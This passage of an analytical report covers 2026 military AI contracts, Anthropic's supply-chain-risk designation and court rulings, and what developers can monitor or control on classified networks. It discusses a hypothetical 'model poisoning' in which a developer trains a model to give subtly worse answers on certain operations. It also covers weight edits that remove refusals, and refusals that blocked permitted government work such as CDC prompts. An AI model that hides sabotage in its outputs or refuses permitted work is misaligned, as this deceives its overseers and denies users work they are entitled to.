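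Contracts normally use "shall not" for a prohibition, so "should not" may be only a recommendation. It is also unclear whether the words about human oversight apply only to weapons. If they apply to both uses, the clause would allow mass surveillance with appropriate supervision. Anthropic's lawyers had resisted words like "appropriate". Axios reported that Alex Turner, the Google DeepMind scientist who opposed the deal, called the clause "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google's wording is broader than OpenAI's in one respect, because it expressly mentions target selection.

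| Supplier | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms until 2026) | No mass surveillance | No lethal autonomous warfare | Undisputed in court; full text unpublished |
| OpenAI (February and March 2026) | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | Banned where another rule requires human control | Excerpts that OpenAI published |
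| Google (April 2026) | "Should not" be used for mass surveillance | "Should not" be used without appropriate human oversight | Contract language quoted in one news report |
| xAI (February 2026) | No limit known beyond the law | No limit known beyond the law | A defense official confirmed the "all lawful use" standard |

Less is known about the companies that joined in May. The Department of War's announcement, *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*, includes no contract language beyond the phrase "lawful operational use". The cloud hosts and the chipmaker may have had little to negotiate.

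Pressure from employees has so far changed less than it did in 2018. That year, about 4,000 Google workers signed a petition against Project Maven, a program to analyze drone video, and the company let the contract expire, according to The Next Web. Nearly 600 signed an open letter against the 2026 deal, according to Fortune, but Google went ahead. OpenAI's March additions, however, followed a public backlash that included a user boycott and a letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees supporting Anthropic's position.

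Asking for limits has since become riskier. Trump's June memorandum told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with waivers of up to a year. One of those policies is that no company should have the capability to "prevent use of" an AI system that the military depends on. The Council on Foreign Relations described this as a rule against suppliers that repeatedly limit government use, and said that people largely saw it as a response to the Anthropic dispute. The text is less clear. Taken literally, the policy threatens OpenAI's filters, which can block requests, more than the written limits that Anthropic wanted, which would give a developer no technical means of stopping anyone.

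### Who should set the limits

The administration's case rests partly on democratic accountability. Voters elect the president who commands the armed forces and the Congress that writes the laws, but not the heads of AI companies. A company can also change its rules, as OpenAI and Google did when they dropped their bans on military work. And a department that buys from several suppliers would have to fight under several sets of private rules, each defining "surveillance" differently.

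Amodei concedes that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that it may choose contractors who share its vision. He claimed only that Anthropic could decline to provide its product for two uses. Mowshowitz made the same argument more bluntly. He wrote that the military takes orders only from the president, that Anthropic decides what to do with its own property, and that a department wanting a more obedient supplier should find one. Suppliers do turn down military work. Google, for example, withdrew from the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest, officially for lack of resources, but still signed its classified agreement.

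The department's best argument against Anthropic's terms is that conditions on a sale still apply after officers have built their work around the model, when replacing it could take months. If a company refuses to sell, the department can look elsewhere before anyone depends on the product. The argument is weaker than it looks, because the department knew about both prohibitions when it signed the 2025 agreement, and Amodei offered to keep the models available during a handover.

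A supplier's technical knowledge matters more for limits on weapons than for limits on surveillance. Anthropic has seen Claude fail in training and testing, so it is well placed to judge whether the model might mistake a school bus for a troop carrier. If Anthropic warned of that risk, a general would need good evidence from the department's own tests to override the warning. A limit based on unreliability should expire once the model becomes reliable enough. Whether the government should compile profiles of Americans from purchased data is mostly a political question. An AI company has no special expertise on it, though it can refuse to take part, as any business can.

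Heidy Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, objects to giving companies this role at all. She told The Intercept that it was worrying to see private corporations make "determinations in warfare that are ultimately state obligations". She meant both the targets a model recommends and the guardrails a company places on a state's military. Under the laws of war, a government cannot pass its responsibility for an unlawful attack to a software supplier.

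She also criticized the idea of a military model with few safeguards, so her position does not imply support for an any-lawful-use term. She thinks developers have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products, and she wants independent assessors to do it. Her objection applies to both Anthropic's red lines and OpenAI's filters. It is less persuasive against a company that simply refuses to sell, because the state still makes its own decisions.

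Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to settle these questions. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, and they can rewrite it in private, as OpenAI and the department did over one weekend. A law against searching purchased data about Americans without a warrant would bind the department whichever model it used, and whether or not a single search counted as "tracking". Amodei noted that the practice already faces bipartisan opposition in Congress. Axios reported in April that Congress had stalled on military AI. By July a Senate committee had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but committee approval does not make them law.

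## What the developer learns about military use

A developer can act on a broken promise only if it finds out. It can usually find out by itself on its public service, but on a classified network it depends on what other people choose to tell it.

### What disappears on a classified network

A developer has a copy of every prompt and answer on its public service unless a business customer has negotiated otherwise. It also has each user's email address, IP address and earlier requests, and often their payment details.

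The developer can use this history to spot patterns that no single prompt would reveal, such as one account asking about the movements of 400 different people, or 20 new users sending prompts with the same unusual wording.

None of this crosses an air gap, and the developer may not know how many users its model has. Anthropic's March 2026 complaint against the government described Claude as "reportedly" the department's most widely used frontier model and cited a *New York Times* article. Lawyers sometimes cite a newspaper for something their client knows but may not disclose, so the citation doesn't prove that Anthropic didn't know.

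The court record is better evidence. The US District Court for the Northern District of California listed as an undisputed fact that Anthropic "does not have direct visibility" into how the department uses its model. The word "direct" is important because a company without a direct view can still hear things from people who have one. In its parallel case in Washington, Anthropic argued in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that it had "no visibility" once Claude was on a classified system, but the declaration it relied on denied only "direct visibility".

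The finding also covers only Anthropic. OpenAI planned to run its own filters on classified networks with cleared staff, so it may learn more about military use than Anthropic does, but no court has examined its arrangement.

### Engineers at the customer's site

A forward-deployed engineer can learn more than anyone else on the developer's side. An engineer who sits with an analyst may see the prompt, the answer, the surrounding software and what the analyst does next. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Emil Michael said Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" in the department, while its competitors had been slower to offer such engineers.

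Anthropic told the Washington court that only the department can give its cleared engineers access to a deployed model, and that they work on the department's behalf and under its oversight. Mowshowitz reports that the contract talks dealt partly with assurances about these engineers, so the two sides evidently did not consider the engineers' role settled.

What an engineer may tell the company's management depends on the information. Under the general rules for classified material, the recipient must have a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know for government work. A company with a facility clearance must have a cleared senior manager, so clearance may not be the main obstacle. But that manager may have no official need to know what an analyst asked Claude about a particular raid. Checking whether a customer is keeping its contract is the company's business, and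 the department could reasonably decide that it isn't government work.

Engineers can pass on unclassified information more freely, such as a complaint that the model is slow or keeps mistranslating a dialect, though someone may first have to check that the example reveals nothing sensitive. No published contract text appears to specify whether engineers must, or even may, report suspected misuse to their employer. An engineer who saw something unlawful could report it to a cleared inspector general, but that would inform the government, not the company.

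### Reports from integrators

Palantir held regular check-ins with Anthropic, according to *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026). Such meetings can reveal technical faults, the features users want, and perhaps the kind of mission a model supports. The integrator's staff must follow the same secrecy rules, so their reports may leave out details that would show whether a use broke the terms.

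Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the company worked "closely with our partners to ensure compliance" with its usage policies. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had complied in every case. Because Anthropic couldn't read the prompts, this confidence must have rested largely on what its partners and the department had told it.

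An integrator has little reason to volunteer bad news to the developer, because its customer is the department, which might resent a contractor that reported the department's conduct to a supplier. Albergotti reports that Palantir also declines on principle to control how the US government uses its technology. Based on conversations with people at the company, he adds that language models usually make up only 10% to 20% of a custom Palantir application. Even a full report on Claude's part of the program might therefore not show what the rest of the program did with Claude's answers.

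Contractors sometimes reveal a planned use by asking for permission. In 2025, contractors working with federal law enforcement asked Anthropic to allow tasks that included surveillance of US citizens, and Anthropic refused. It learned about the plans because its rules did not allow them. A developer that agrees to an any-lawful-use term loses this source of information, because contractors that already have permission have no reason to ask.

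### Briefings under the July 2025 contracts

The department also agreed to share some information with developers itself. The Intercept obtained contract documents through its lawsuit and found an information-sharing provision in all four July 2025 agreements.

The department could give the companies test datasets for military uses, along with "appropriate briefings on DoD operational missions and threats". The briefings were supposed to inform the development and release of new technology. They could also cover how the technology might apply to operational problems, or the department's plans to adopt more AI.

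The companies had to share information in return. They promised feedback on the department's AI strategy, briefings on how their models performed, case studies, and forecasts of future models' capabilities. Their engineers and policy experts would join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. They would also run "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" to predict the dangers of coming models, including their own. Google's additional duties included teaching seminars on responsible AI and briefing the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI.

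Heidy Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, objected that the companies' risk forecasts had so far offered little evidence and favored risks that suited the companies. Her criticism concerns what the department learns from developers. The weakness in what developers learn is that the department decides which briefings are "appropriate".

A developer can learn from these briefings what the military wants to do and which enemies it worries about. This helps with product design, and one stated aim of the contracts was the "iterative refinement" of models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. But the developer doesn't learn from a mission briefing what anyone typed during the mission. The provisions that The Intercept describes do not require the department to report misuse or accidents.

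The briefings may not have covered Claude's most important military work, because Claude had entered classified systems through contractors. The July agreement was Anthropic's first direct one with the department's AI office. Under it, Anthropic helped the department explore possible uses, and officials said Claude was the best choice for some of the proposals. Anthropic therefore learned what the department might do with a future product. Only cleared staff with a need to know could receive the classified briefings, though managers could presumably hear what came up in unclassified ones.

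Sophia Goodfriend, the Cambridge researcher, told The Intercept that the contracts showed the companies were "far more closely integrated" into the department's AI development than people had understood. This is compatible with Anthropic's evidence that it cannot see how the department uses Claude, because a developer can work closely with officials on what a tool should do and still know very little about how they use it.

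### The operation to capture Nicolás Maduro

In early January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. No Americans died, but Cuba and Venezuela said the raid killed dozens of their soldiers and security personnel. Two people with knowledge of the operation told Axios that the military used Claude during the raid as well as to prepare for it. Axios could not confirm what Claude did.

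Albergotti reported that Claude appeared, through Palantir's platform, on the screens of officials monitoring the capture. In his own judgment, Claude played "no meaningful role" because the technology was not yet good enough. He had discussed with people at Palantir how the company uses language models.

Soon afterward, an Anthropic official discussed the operation with a senior Palantir executive at a regular check-in. The executive came away thinking that Anthropic disapproved and reported the conversation to the Pentagon, according to a senior defense official who spoke to Albergotti.

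Accounts differ on what the Anthropic official asked, and therefore on whether Anthropic already knew that Claude had been used in the raid. According to Pirate Wires, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that someone at Anthropic wanted to know specifically how Claude was used. A senior administration official told Axios that the question was whether Claude had been used at all, and that the wording implied disapproval "because obviously there was kinetic fire during that raid, people were shot" (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026).

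Anthropic called the account of the exchange "false". Its spokesperson said the company had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the department, or with partners such as Palantir "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". That exception leaves room for a misunderstanding, because someone might ask "Did Claude hold up during the raid?" as a technical question and be heard as starting a complaint.

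Michael took it as a warning. On a podcast in March, he said he had imagined a guardrail or refusal stopping the software in "the next fight like this one" and leaving people at risk. He went to Hegseth, and Ma quotes Michael as describing "a whoa moment for the whole leadership", when leaders realized how much they depended on one supplier.

Michael later cited what appears to be the same conversation to justify the supply chain risk designation. He wrote that Anthropic's leadership had questioned a use of Claude that its contract clearly permitted. In a court declaration, he traced this to a comment an unnamed Anthropic executive had made to a software vendor. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that nothing in the department's record showed whether the comment was about Claude's abilities, the law, morality or something else. Michael identified no step Anthropic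 had taken to stop the use. Neither side disputed that, before the department acted against Anthropic, Amodei had told it the company had no objection.

The court record supports the claim that someone at Anthropic said something about an operation, and that the company did not obstruct it. The claim that the remark expressed disapproval is weaker, because it comes from officials describing a conversation they apparently did not attend, and Anthropic denies it.

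If the officials' account is right, Anthropic had to ask a contractor about its own model's role in a major operation. The Pentagon soon learned of the question, but there is no sign that Anthropic got an answer.

The department had some reason to be wary, because the raid was a sensitive military operation and a commander needs to know beforehand if a supplier might object. But Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that administration officials also said it was unworkable to argue over individual uses with Anthropic "before or after the fact". If officials treat even a later question as interference, a developer cannot check compliance by asking. Other suppliers saw what happened to Anthropic and may decide not to ask how their models were used.

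### Reported use in the war with Iran

Much of what the public knows about Claude's use in Iran comes from journalists. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). The strikes began on February 28, hours after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude.

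*Anthropic CEO Doesn't Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* (Manson and Chang, 2026) reported that Palantir's Maven used Claude and other AI tools to help generate "points of interest" and speed up decisions. It does not separate Claude's work from that of the other tools, and a point of interest is not necessarily a target. Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 by April 6. The average does not show how long anyone spent on a target, because many people could work at once and planners may have chosen some targets before the war.

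On the first day, a missile strike on an elementary school in the city of Minab killed an estimated 120 children. Asked in June whether Claude had played a role, Amodei said "we don't know exactly how these models were used". He still said that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, explaining that he thought the military had followed the principle that a human makes the final decision.

Amodei could not have confirmed this from Anthropic's own records. His belief presumably came from the department's assurances or from his general understanding of how Maven works. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, warned that faster targeting could reduce human approval to a "rubber stamp". An investigator checking for this would need to know what evidence the officer saw and how long they spent on it. Anthropic had no direct access to either.

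It is also unclear whether AI contributed to the strike. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States at fault and suggested that outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake, according to a *New York Times* report described in Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*. US officials thought it unlikely that AI was to blame, according to *Times* reporting cited on Science Friday. The Pentagon was still investigating in June and had not publicly accepted responsibility. Outdated data would not by itself show whether Claude contributed, because a model might have repeated an outdated record or people might have chosen the target without using a model.

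A developer's managers can learn about military use from news reports when they hear nothing through official channels, but journalists and their sources decide what gets reported, and the developer may be unable to check it. Information stays classified even after a newspaper prints it, so a cleared employee who knows a story is wrong may be unable to tell an uncleared boss. Anthropic would not comment on whether the military had used Claude in any operation, which could mean either that it was keeping the information secret or that it didn't know.

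### One prohibited request on three systems

Suppose a defense analyst has bought location records for 50,000 Americans and asks a model to list everyone who attended a particular protest. Assume the developer's terms prohibit this on all three systems below, but the model answers.

| | Public service | GenAI.mil | Air-gapped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the prompt | The developer | The department or its cloud host | The department or a contractor inside the network |
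| What identifies the analyst | An email address, payment details and an internet address | A government log-in | A government log-in, possibly through an integrator's program |
| Who could see a warning from a filter | The developer's safety staff | Probably the department; the developer's access is not public | Whoever the department allows, which may include cleared developer staff |
| How the developer's management would probably learn of it | From its own monitoring | From the department or a news report | From a cleared employee, an integrator, a briefing or a news report, if at all |

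On the public service, the developer could find the request the same day and search the account for similar ones. It might not realize that the analyst worked for the government, especially if the request came from a personal account.

GenAI.mil is harder to assess. Secrecy law would not usually stop the department from showing an unclassified prompt to the developer, but neither the department nor OpenAI has said publicly who can read the platform's logs. The department is probably best placed to catch the analyst, and it could discipline them without telling OpenAI.

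On the air-gapped network, an engineer might see the request on a screen, an integrator might have it in a log, and a filter like Claude Gov's might give it a high risk score. But anyone who knew about the request would need the department's permission to share the details with the developer's management. If the department had approved the search, it would be deciding whether to release evidence against itself.

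### Enforcement, investigations and improvements

Anthropic's two prohibitions could still influence the military even if no one monitors compliance. Department lawyers read contracts, and an official who wants to comply may drop a plan that the terms forbid. The terms do much less to restrain an official who ignores them or reads them loosely, unless Anthropic hears about it.

The loss of visibility also weakens some of the evidence in Anthropic's favor. Amodei told the department he knew of no case where the usage restrictions had obstructed a military operation, and Anthropic said it had received only positive feedback on Claude's performance. Both statements may be true, but Anthropic cannot see how Claude is used in military operations, so it learns mainly what its customers choose to report.

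To investigate a mistaken strike, an engineer would want the exact prompt, the documents given to the model, the model version, its answer, and a record of what people and other software did with that answer. The developer might discover from these records that the model had misread a date, but without them it can only describe how the model tends to behave. The department may have the records, but it may lack the developer's knowledge of how the model was trained.

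When the commercial Claude refused prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Anthropic found out and helped fix the problem. A similar fault on a secret network could last for months if users found a way around it and didn't complain.

Developers can still improve a model that they can't observe. Anthropic built Claude Gov partly from national security agencies' feedback, and the test data promised in the July 2025 contracts could show developers what kinds of work the model gets wrong. Officials could also rewrite the description of a failure with invented names and places so that engineers without security clearances could work on it. Each of these methods requires someone at the department to notice the fault, describe it accurately and get permission to share it.

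Albergotti compares AI developers with the maker of a fighter jet, who might warn that the plane becomes unreliable above a certain G-force but doesn't demand a promise that no pilot will exceed it. The comparison is fair as an argument about who should make military decisions. But aircraft makers commonly receive maintenance and accident reports, which they can use to learn when a part has failed and to design a better one. None of the published contract provisions guarantees an AI developer similar information.

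## What the developer can change or stop after delivery

A developer that learned of a prohibited use could try to stop it by switching off the running model, altering the model in place, training the next version to behave differently, or ending the contract. The Defense Department initially conflated these options in its case against Anthropic, and much of the litigation was spent distinguishing them.

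### Four kinds of control

A developer that runs a model on its own service can switch the model off within minutes, for one account or for everyone. It cannot do this on an air-gapped network, where the weights are on a computer in someone else's data center and the model will keep answering for as long as that computer runs.

On its own service, a developer can change a model's weights, its standing instructions and the filters that run alongside it, and customers may notice only that the answers are different. On an air-gapped network, the people who run the system can edit the instructions and filters, but the developer cannot. These operators may also be better placed than the developer to change the weights. EdgeRunner's researchers made a model refuse less by editing its weights without retraining it, and someone with access to Claude Gov's files could try the same. Anthropic's contracts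 may forbid this, but their full text is not public.

The developer decides how to train the next version, but not always when that version replaces the old one. Companies routinely retire older models from their own services on dates they choose, whereas the operator of an air-gapped network can keep the old model running.

The developer has a legal right to end the contract, but the practical effect depends on where the model is hosted. If the model runs on the developer's own service, the developer can enforce the termination by closing the account. A copy on an air-gapped network keeps working after the contract ends, so the developer has to rely on the department to delete it or on a court to order the deletion.

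| Control | Air-gapped network | Cloud service the developer operates |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the running model | No | Yes, within minutes |
| Alter it in place | No, though the operator can change instructions and filters | Yes |
| Shape the next version | Yes, but the customer decides whether to install it | Yes, and the developer usually decides when to switch |
| End the contract | On paper; the copy keeps running until someone removes it | Yes, and the developer can cut off access itself |

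OpenAI's arrangement for classified work falls somewhere in between. It plans to run its own filters there, which would let it change part of the product in place as long as its cleared staff kept their access. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it could also shut the model down, or whether the department's administrators could reverse a change they disliked.

### The dispute over a remote shutdown

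Emil Michael, who had led the contract talks, also wrote the risk assessment behind Anthropic's designation. He finished the four-page memorandum on March 2, 2026, the first business day after Hegseth had announced the outcome on social media. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought the department had crossed its red lines. He wrote that the model could "drift", getting worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He also described Claude as a black box controlled by "a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or back doors (concealed ways into a system).

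Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the later appeal ruling at length, adds that Michael cited the company's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". Anthropic can do this to a model on its own service, but Michael was writing about models on the department's systems, and the department's record contained no explanation of how Anthropic could reach them.

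Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, answered in a sworn declaration that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems. The model also cannot degrade or change by itself, so it cannot "drift" in Michael's sense. Anthropic likewise told the appeals court in Washington that it has no back door or remote "kill switch".

The department then changed its position. In a declaration of March 17, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped the claim and discussed only the risk in model updates. In later briefs, the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern".

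On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic lacks any such access. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. The finding about access rests on declarations from Anthropic's executives, but the department was in a good position to refute them. It and its contractors had the machines, and it had begun an audit for malicious or unintended intrusions in Anthropic's technology, but it did not claim that the audit had found any.

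The finding covers Claude on the department's systems, but not a defense contractor's use of the commercial Claude over the internet, because Anthropic could close the contractor's account at any time. Lin noted that contractors were doing government work with software connected to Claude in this way. Closing such an account would not shut off a model during combat, but it could delay the people who build and maintain the military's software.

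### A version cycle

Suppose a developer finishes version one of a military model in January. The cloud host and the department test it for three months and put it into service in April with its weights frozen. If the developer decides in May that the model should never help plan an attack without a human decision, version one will still behave as it did before.

Version two is ready in July. It handles long documents and Farsi better, but it refuses some planning requests that version one accepted. The host and the department test it with prompts that imitate real work and compare its behavior with that of earlier models and people. Under the procedure Ramasamy described, Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests and only responds to the department's feedback and requests.

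In October the department must either accept version two, including its refusals, or keep version one. It can also ask the developer to train the refusals out, but the developer does not have to agree. The developer cannot install version two over the department's objection or take version one away.

The disadvantage of declining new versions grows over time. Version three might be ready the following January and able to enter service in April. By then, the department's working model will be nine months old if it accepted version two, or 15 months old if it kept version one, which will have no information about events since its training. If the developer trained version three in the same way as version two, the department will face the same choice again with an even older model.

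The dates are invented, but the majority in the Washington appeal reasoned the same way. In September 2026 it accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior by training each new version. Whether the company could reach an old version therefore did not settle the matter, because the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny).

The judges were right about the technology. A military that can never upgrade has little choice, and a supplier that controls every upgrade has real influence. But that influence works more slowly and is easier to see than the kind Michael first described. An officer in the middle of an operation uses a version the department has already tested and approved. If version two openly refuses more requests, the department finds out during testing and has months to look for another supplier.

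A hidden change is harder to deal with. The government's later theory was "model poisoning", in which Anthropic would secretly train its own moral and policy judgments into a model before delivery. A developer could, for example, train a model to give subtly worse answers when documents mention a certain kind of operation. The developer would not need access across the air gap, because the behavior would already be in the weights. Lin did not dismiss this as technically impossible, but she found no articulable reason to believe that Anthropic would do it, and no evidence from the department that its existing tests would miss it. She also observed that many software suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update.

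### The two designations

Congress has passed two laws on supply chain risk, and Hegseth used both against Anthropic in early March. The laws overlap in purpose, but differences in their wording largely explain why only one designation survived.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 2011 defense authorization act | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
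| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology that agencies buy |
| Where a supplier can sue | A federal district court, as Anthropic did in California | Only the federal appeals court in Washington |
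| Result for Anthropic | Set aside on August 27, 2026 | Upheld on September 25, 2026, by two votes to one |

Lin read section 3252 as a law against covert acts and hacks. Anthropic had stated its terms openly, and in her view a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking questions or stubbornly insisting on a contract term. She also found that the department had skipped required steps. Hegseth had to determine that no less intrusive measure would work, but the record contained only boilerplate on this point. The department's own regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was still negotiating with the company.

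Besides the designation, Lin's ruling covered Trump's order to every agency to stop using Anthropic's products and Hegseth's announcement that no military contractor could do any business with the company. *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* reproduces an example from her earlier decision in March, in which a company that used Claude for its customer service chatbot could not have been a defense contractor. The government conceded that no statute authorized the contractor ban. Lin held that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and that most of the agencies she was asked to restrain had denied the company a fair chance to respond.

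In the D.C. Circuit appeals court's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk under section 4713. By its own account, Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that prevent it from doing certain tasks, and more than once these had stopped it from doing what government users asked. The judges added that a dispute over an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

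Section 4713 covers the risk that someone will manipulate a product to "deny" its function. Under the majority's reading, training a model to refuse can count as such manipulation. The judges had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's motives were noble, but Bot Mutiny quotes them as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". They also accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every use of Claude by every main contractor.

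### How far the rulings conflict

The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252. It reasoned that a narrower law could not limit a broader one that Congress had assigned to a different court. A supplier can be covered by "any person" without being an "adversary", so both statutory holdings can be correct.

Together they leave the department able to exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them, but a defense contractor can still use Claude for unrelated business. Lin's decision bars the agencies it covers from enforcing the government-wide ban.

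The rulings are much harder to reconcile on the government's motives. Lin concluded that Anthropic's speech was a substantial reason for the measures against it. The D.C. Circuit saw no causal connection, and Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces its argument. The court reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the department gave it a contract in 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026. By the court's account, Hegseth acted only when the company refused the any-lawful-use term.

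Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much the same chronology. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement. The timing cannot settle the matter, because Amodei refused the term and criticized the department in the same statement. Michael's memorandum is better evidence, because it lists both Anthropic's contract terms and the "increasingly hostile manner" of its dealings with the press among the reasons for the designation. That supports Lin's view that speech played a part, though it does not show what Hegseth would have done if Anthropic had refused in private.

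The courts also disagreed about notice. Lin held that the department should have heard Anthropic before acting, because a short exchange could have corrected the department's mistake about remote access. Section 4713 allows an agency to act before giving notice in an urgent case. The company received the formal determination only on March 19, according to Anthropic (2026), and Hegseth refused to reconsider on June 3. The appeals court held that any failure to give earlier notice was harmless, since Anthropic had by then made its case and lost. That is open to doubt, because persuading an official before a decision is usually easier than persuading him to reverse one he has publicly called final.

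### The dissent and the request for rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the oral argument in May, she called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular" overreach. Her dissent rests on the meaning of "manipulate" in the statute. Because the word follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she read it as covering only subversive and deceptive acts. Bot Mutiny quotes her conclusion that Congress had not aimed the law at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Reason notes that she did not decide the free speech question, because she thought the statute gave Hegseth no authority to act.

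Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary in a litigation database, describes the dissent as arguing that Anthropic met the definition of a supply chain risk. The quoted passages argue the opposite, so the summary is probably missing a "not".

Henderson also warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The majority's reasoning does seem to apply to other suppliers, since every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests and decides what goes into the next version. During the argument, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government. Both descriptions fit ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok equally well; the difference is that their developers accepted the department's contract term.

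The technology industry has complained about the resulting uncertainty. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, called the decision troubling because it widens what counts as a supply chain risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, when Congress's records point to a different kind of threat.

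The department's supporters think Lin's ruling made the opposite mistake. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) argued that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Thayer, who also filed a brief for the government in Washington, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. His argument is strongest for trained refusals, which can stop a task without warning, and weaker for Anthropic's two contractual prohibitions, because the company had no technical means of enforcing them.

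On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing en banc, before the court's full bench instead of a panel of three judges. The court had apparently not decided by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court was likely to agree because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction. The exclusion stays in force until a court orders otherwise.

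### Withdrawal as a sanction

A developer's last resort is to stop supplying the customer. Anthropic does not appear to have threatened this, and Amodei offered to help with a handover. The department ended the relationship, and the difficulty it had doing so indicates how much damage a developer could do by withdrawing suddenly.

Hegseth's letter excluding Anthropic took effect immediately and gave the company 30 days to appeal. The department's order to remove Claude allowed 180 days and extended the ban to current and future contracts with defense companies. The department missed that deadline by about a month, and Claude kept working in the meantime. If Claude had become unavailable on the first day, some classified systems would probably have lacked a working replacement for weeks or months.

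Anthropic could not have caused an overnight loss on an air-gapped network. It could have withheld new versions and technical help, which would have hurt the department gradually. An overnight loss is a greater danger on a service that the developer runs, so Michael's first warning fits such a service better than Claude Gov. The department has since turned to OpenAI, which plans to operate its own filters and would therefore have more technical control than Anthropic had. None of OpenAI's published clauses sets how much notice the company would have to give before ending the agreement, though parts of the contract that remain secret may protect the department.

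Withdrawal also hurts the developer. Anthropic estimated that the full set of government measures would cut its revenue from defense-related clients by 50% to 100% and cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The government did not rebut these estimates, but they include the effect of a public blacklisting, so a quiet exit would cost less. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a civilian contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

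A developer's threat to withdraw gives it leverage mostly when the customer has no substitute ready. In February the department had only one model on its classified networks. With several suppliers, and military software that can switch between them, the department could keep operating if any one of them withdrew. It could also decline a version it disliked without falling far behind.

### Compelling a developer to supply

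Besides looking for substitutes, the government demanded that Anthropic keep providing its services. When Trump banned Anthropic, he told the company to be helpful during the six-month phase-out or face "major civil and criminal consequences". Hegseth announced that Anthropic "will continue to provide" its services for up to six months. Clearinghouse notes that Anthropic, in its emergency motion, pointed out the contradiction of the department demanding continued service from a supplier that it had forbidden its own contractors to use.

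Hegseth did not carry out his earlier threat to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. Lin treated the threat as evidence that the department never really feared sabotage, because it could not sensibly consider the company both indispensable and an enemy.

Her inference is only partly convincing. A country may depend on a hostile neighbor for gas, which makes the hostility dangerous. An official could likewise believe that Claude was essential and that Anthropic's refusals made it unreliable. It would be much harder for an official to believe that Anthropic might secretly poison its models and still want to force the company to make more of them.

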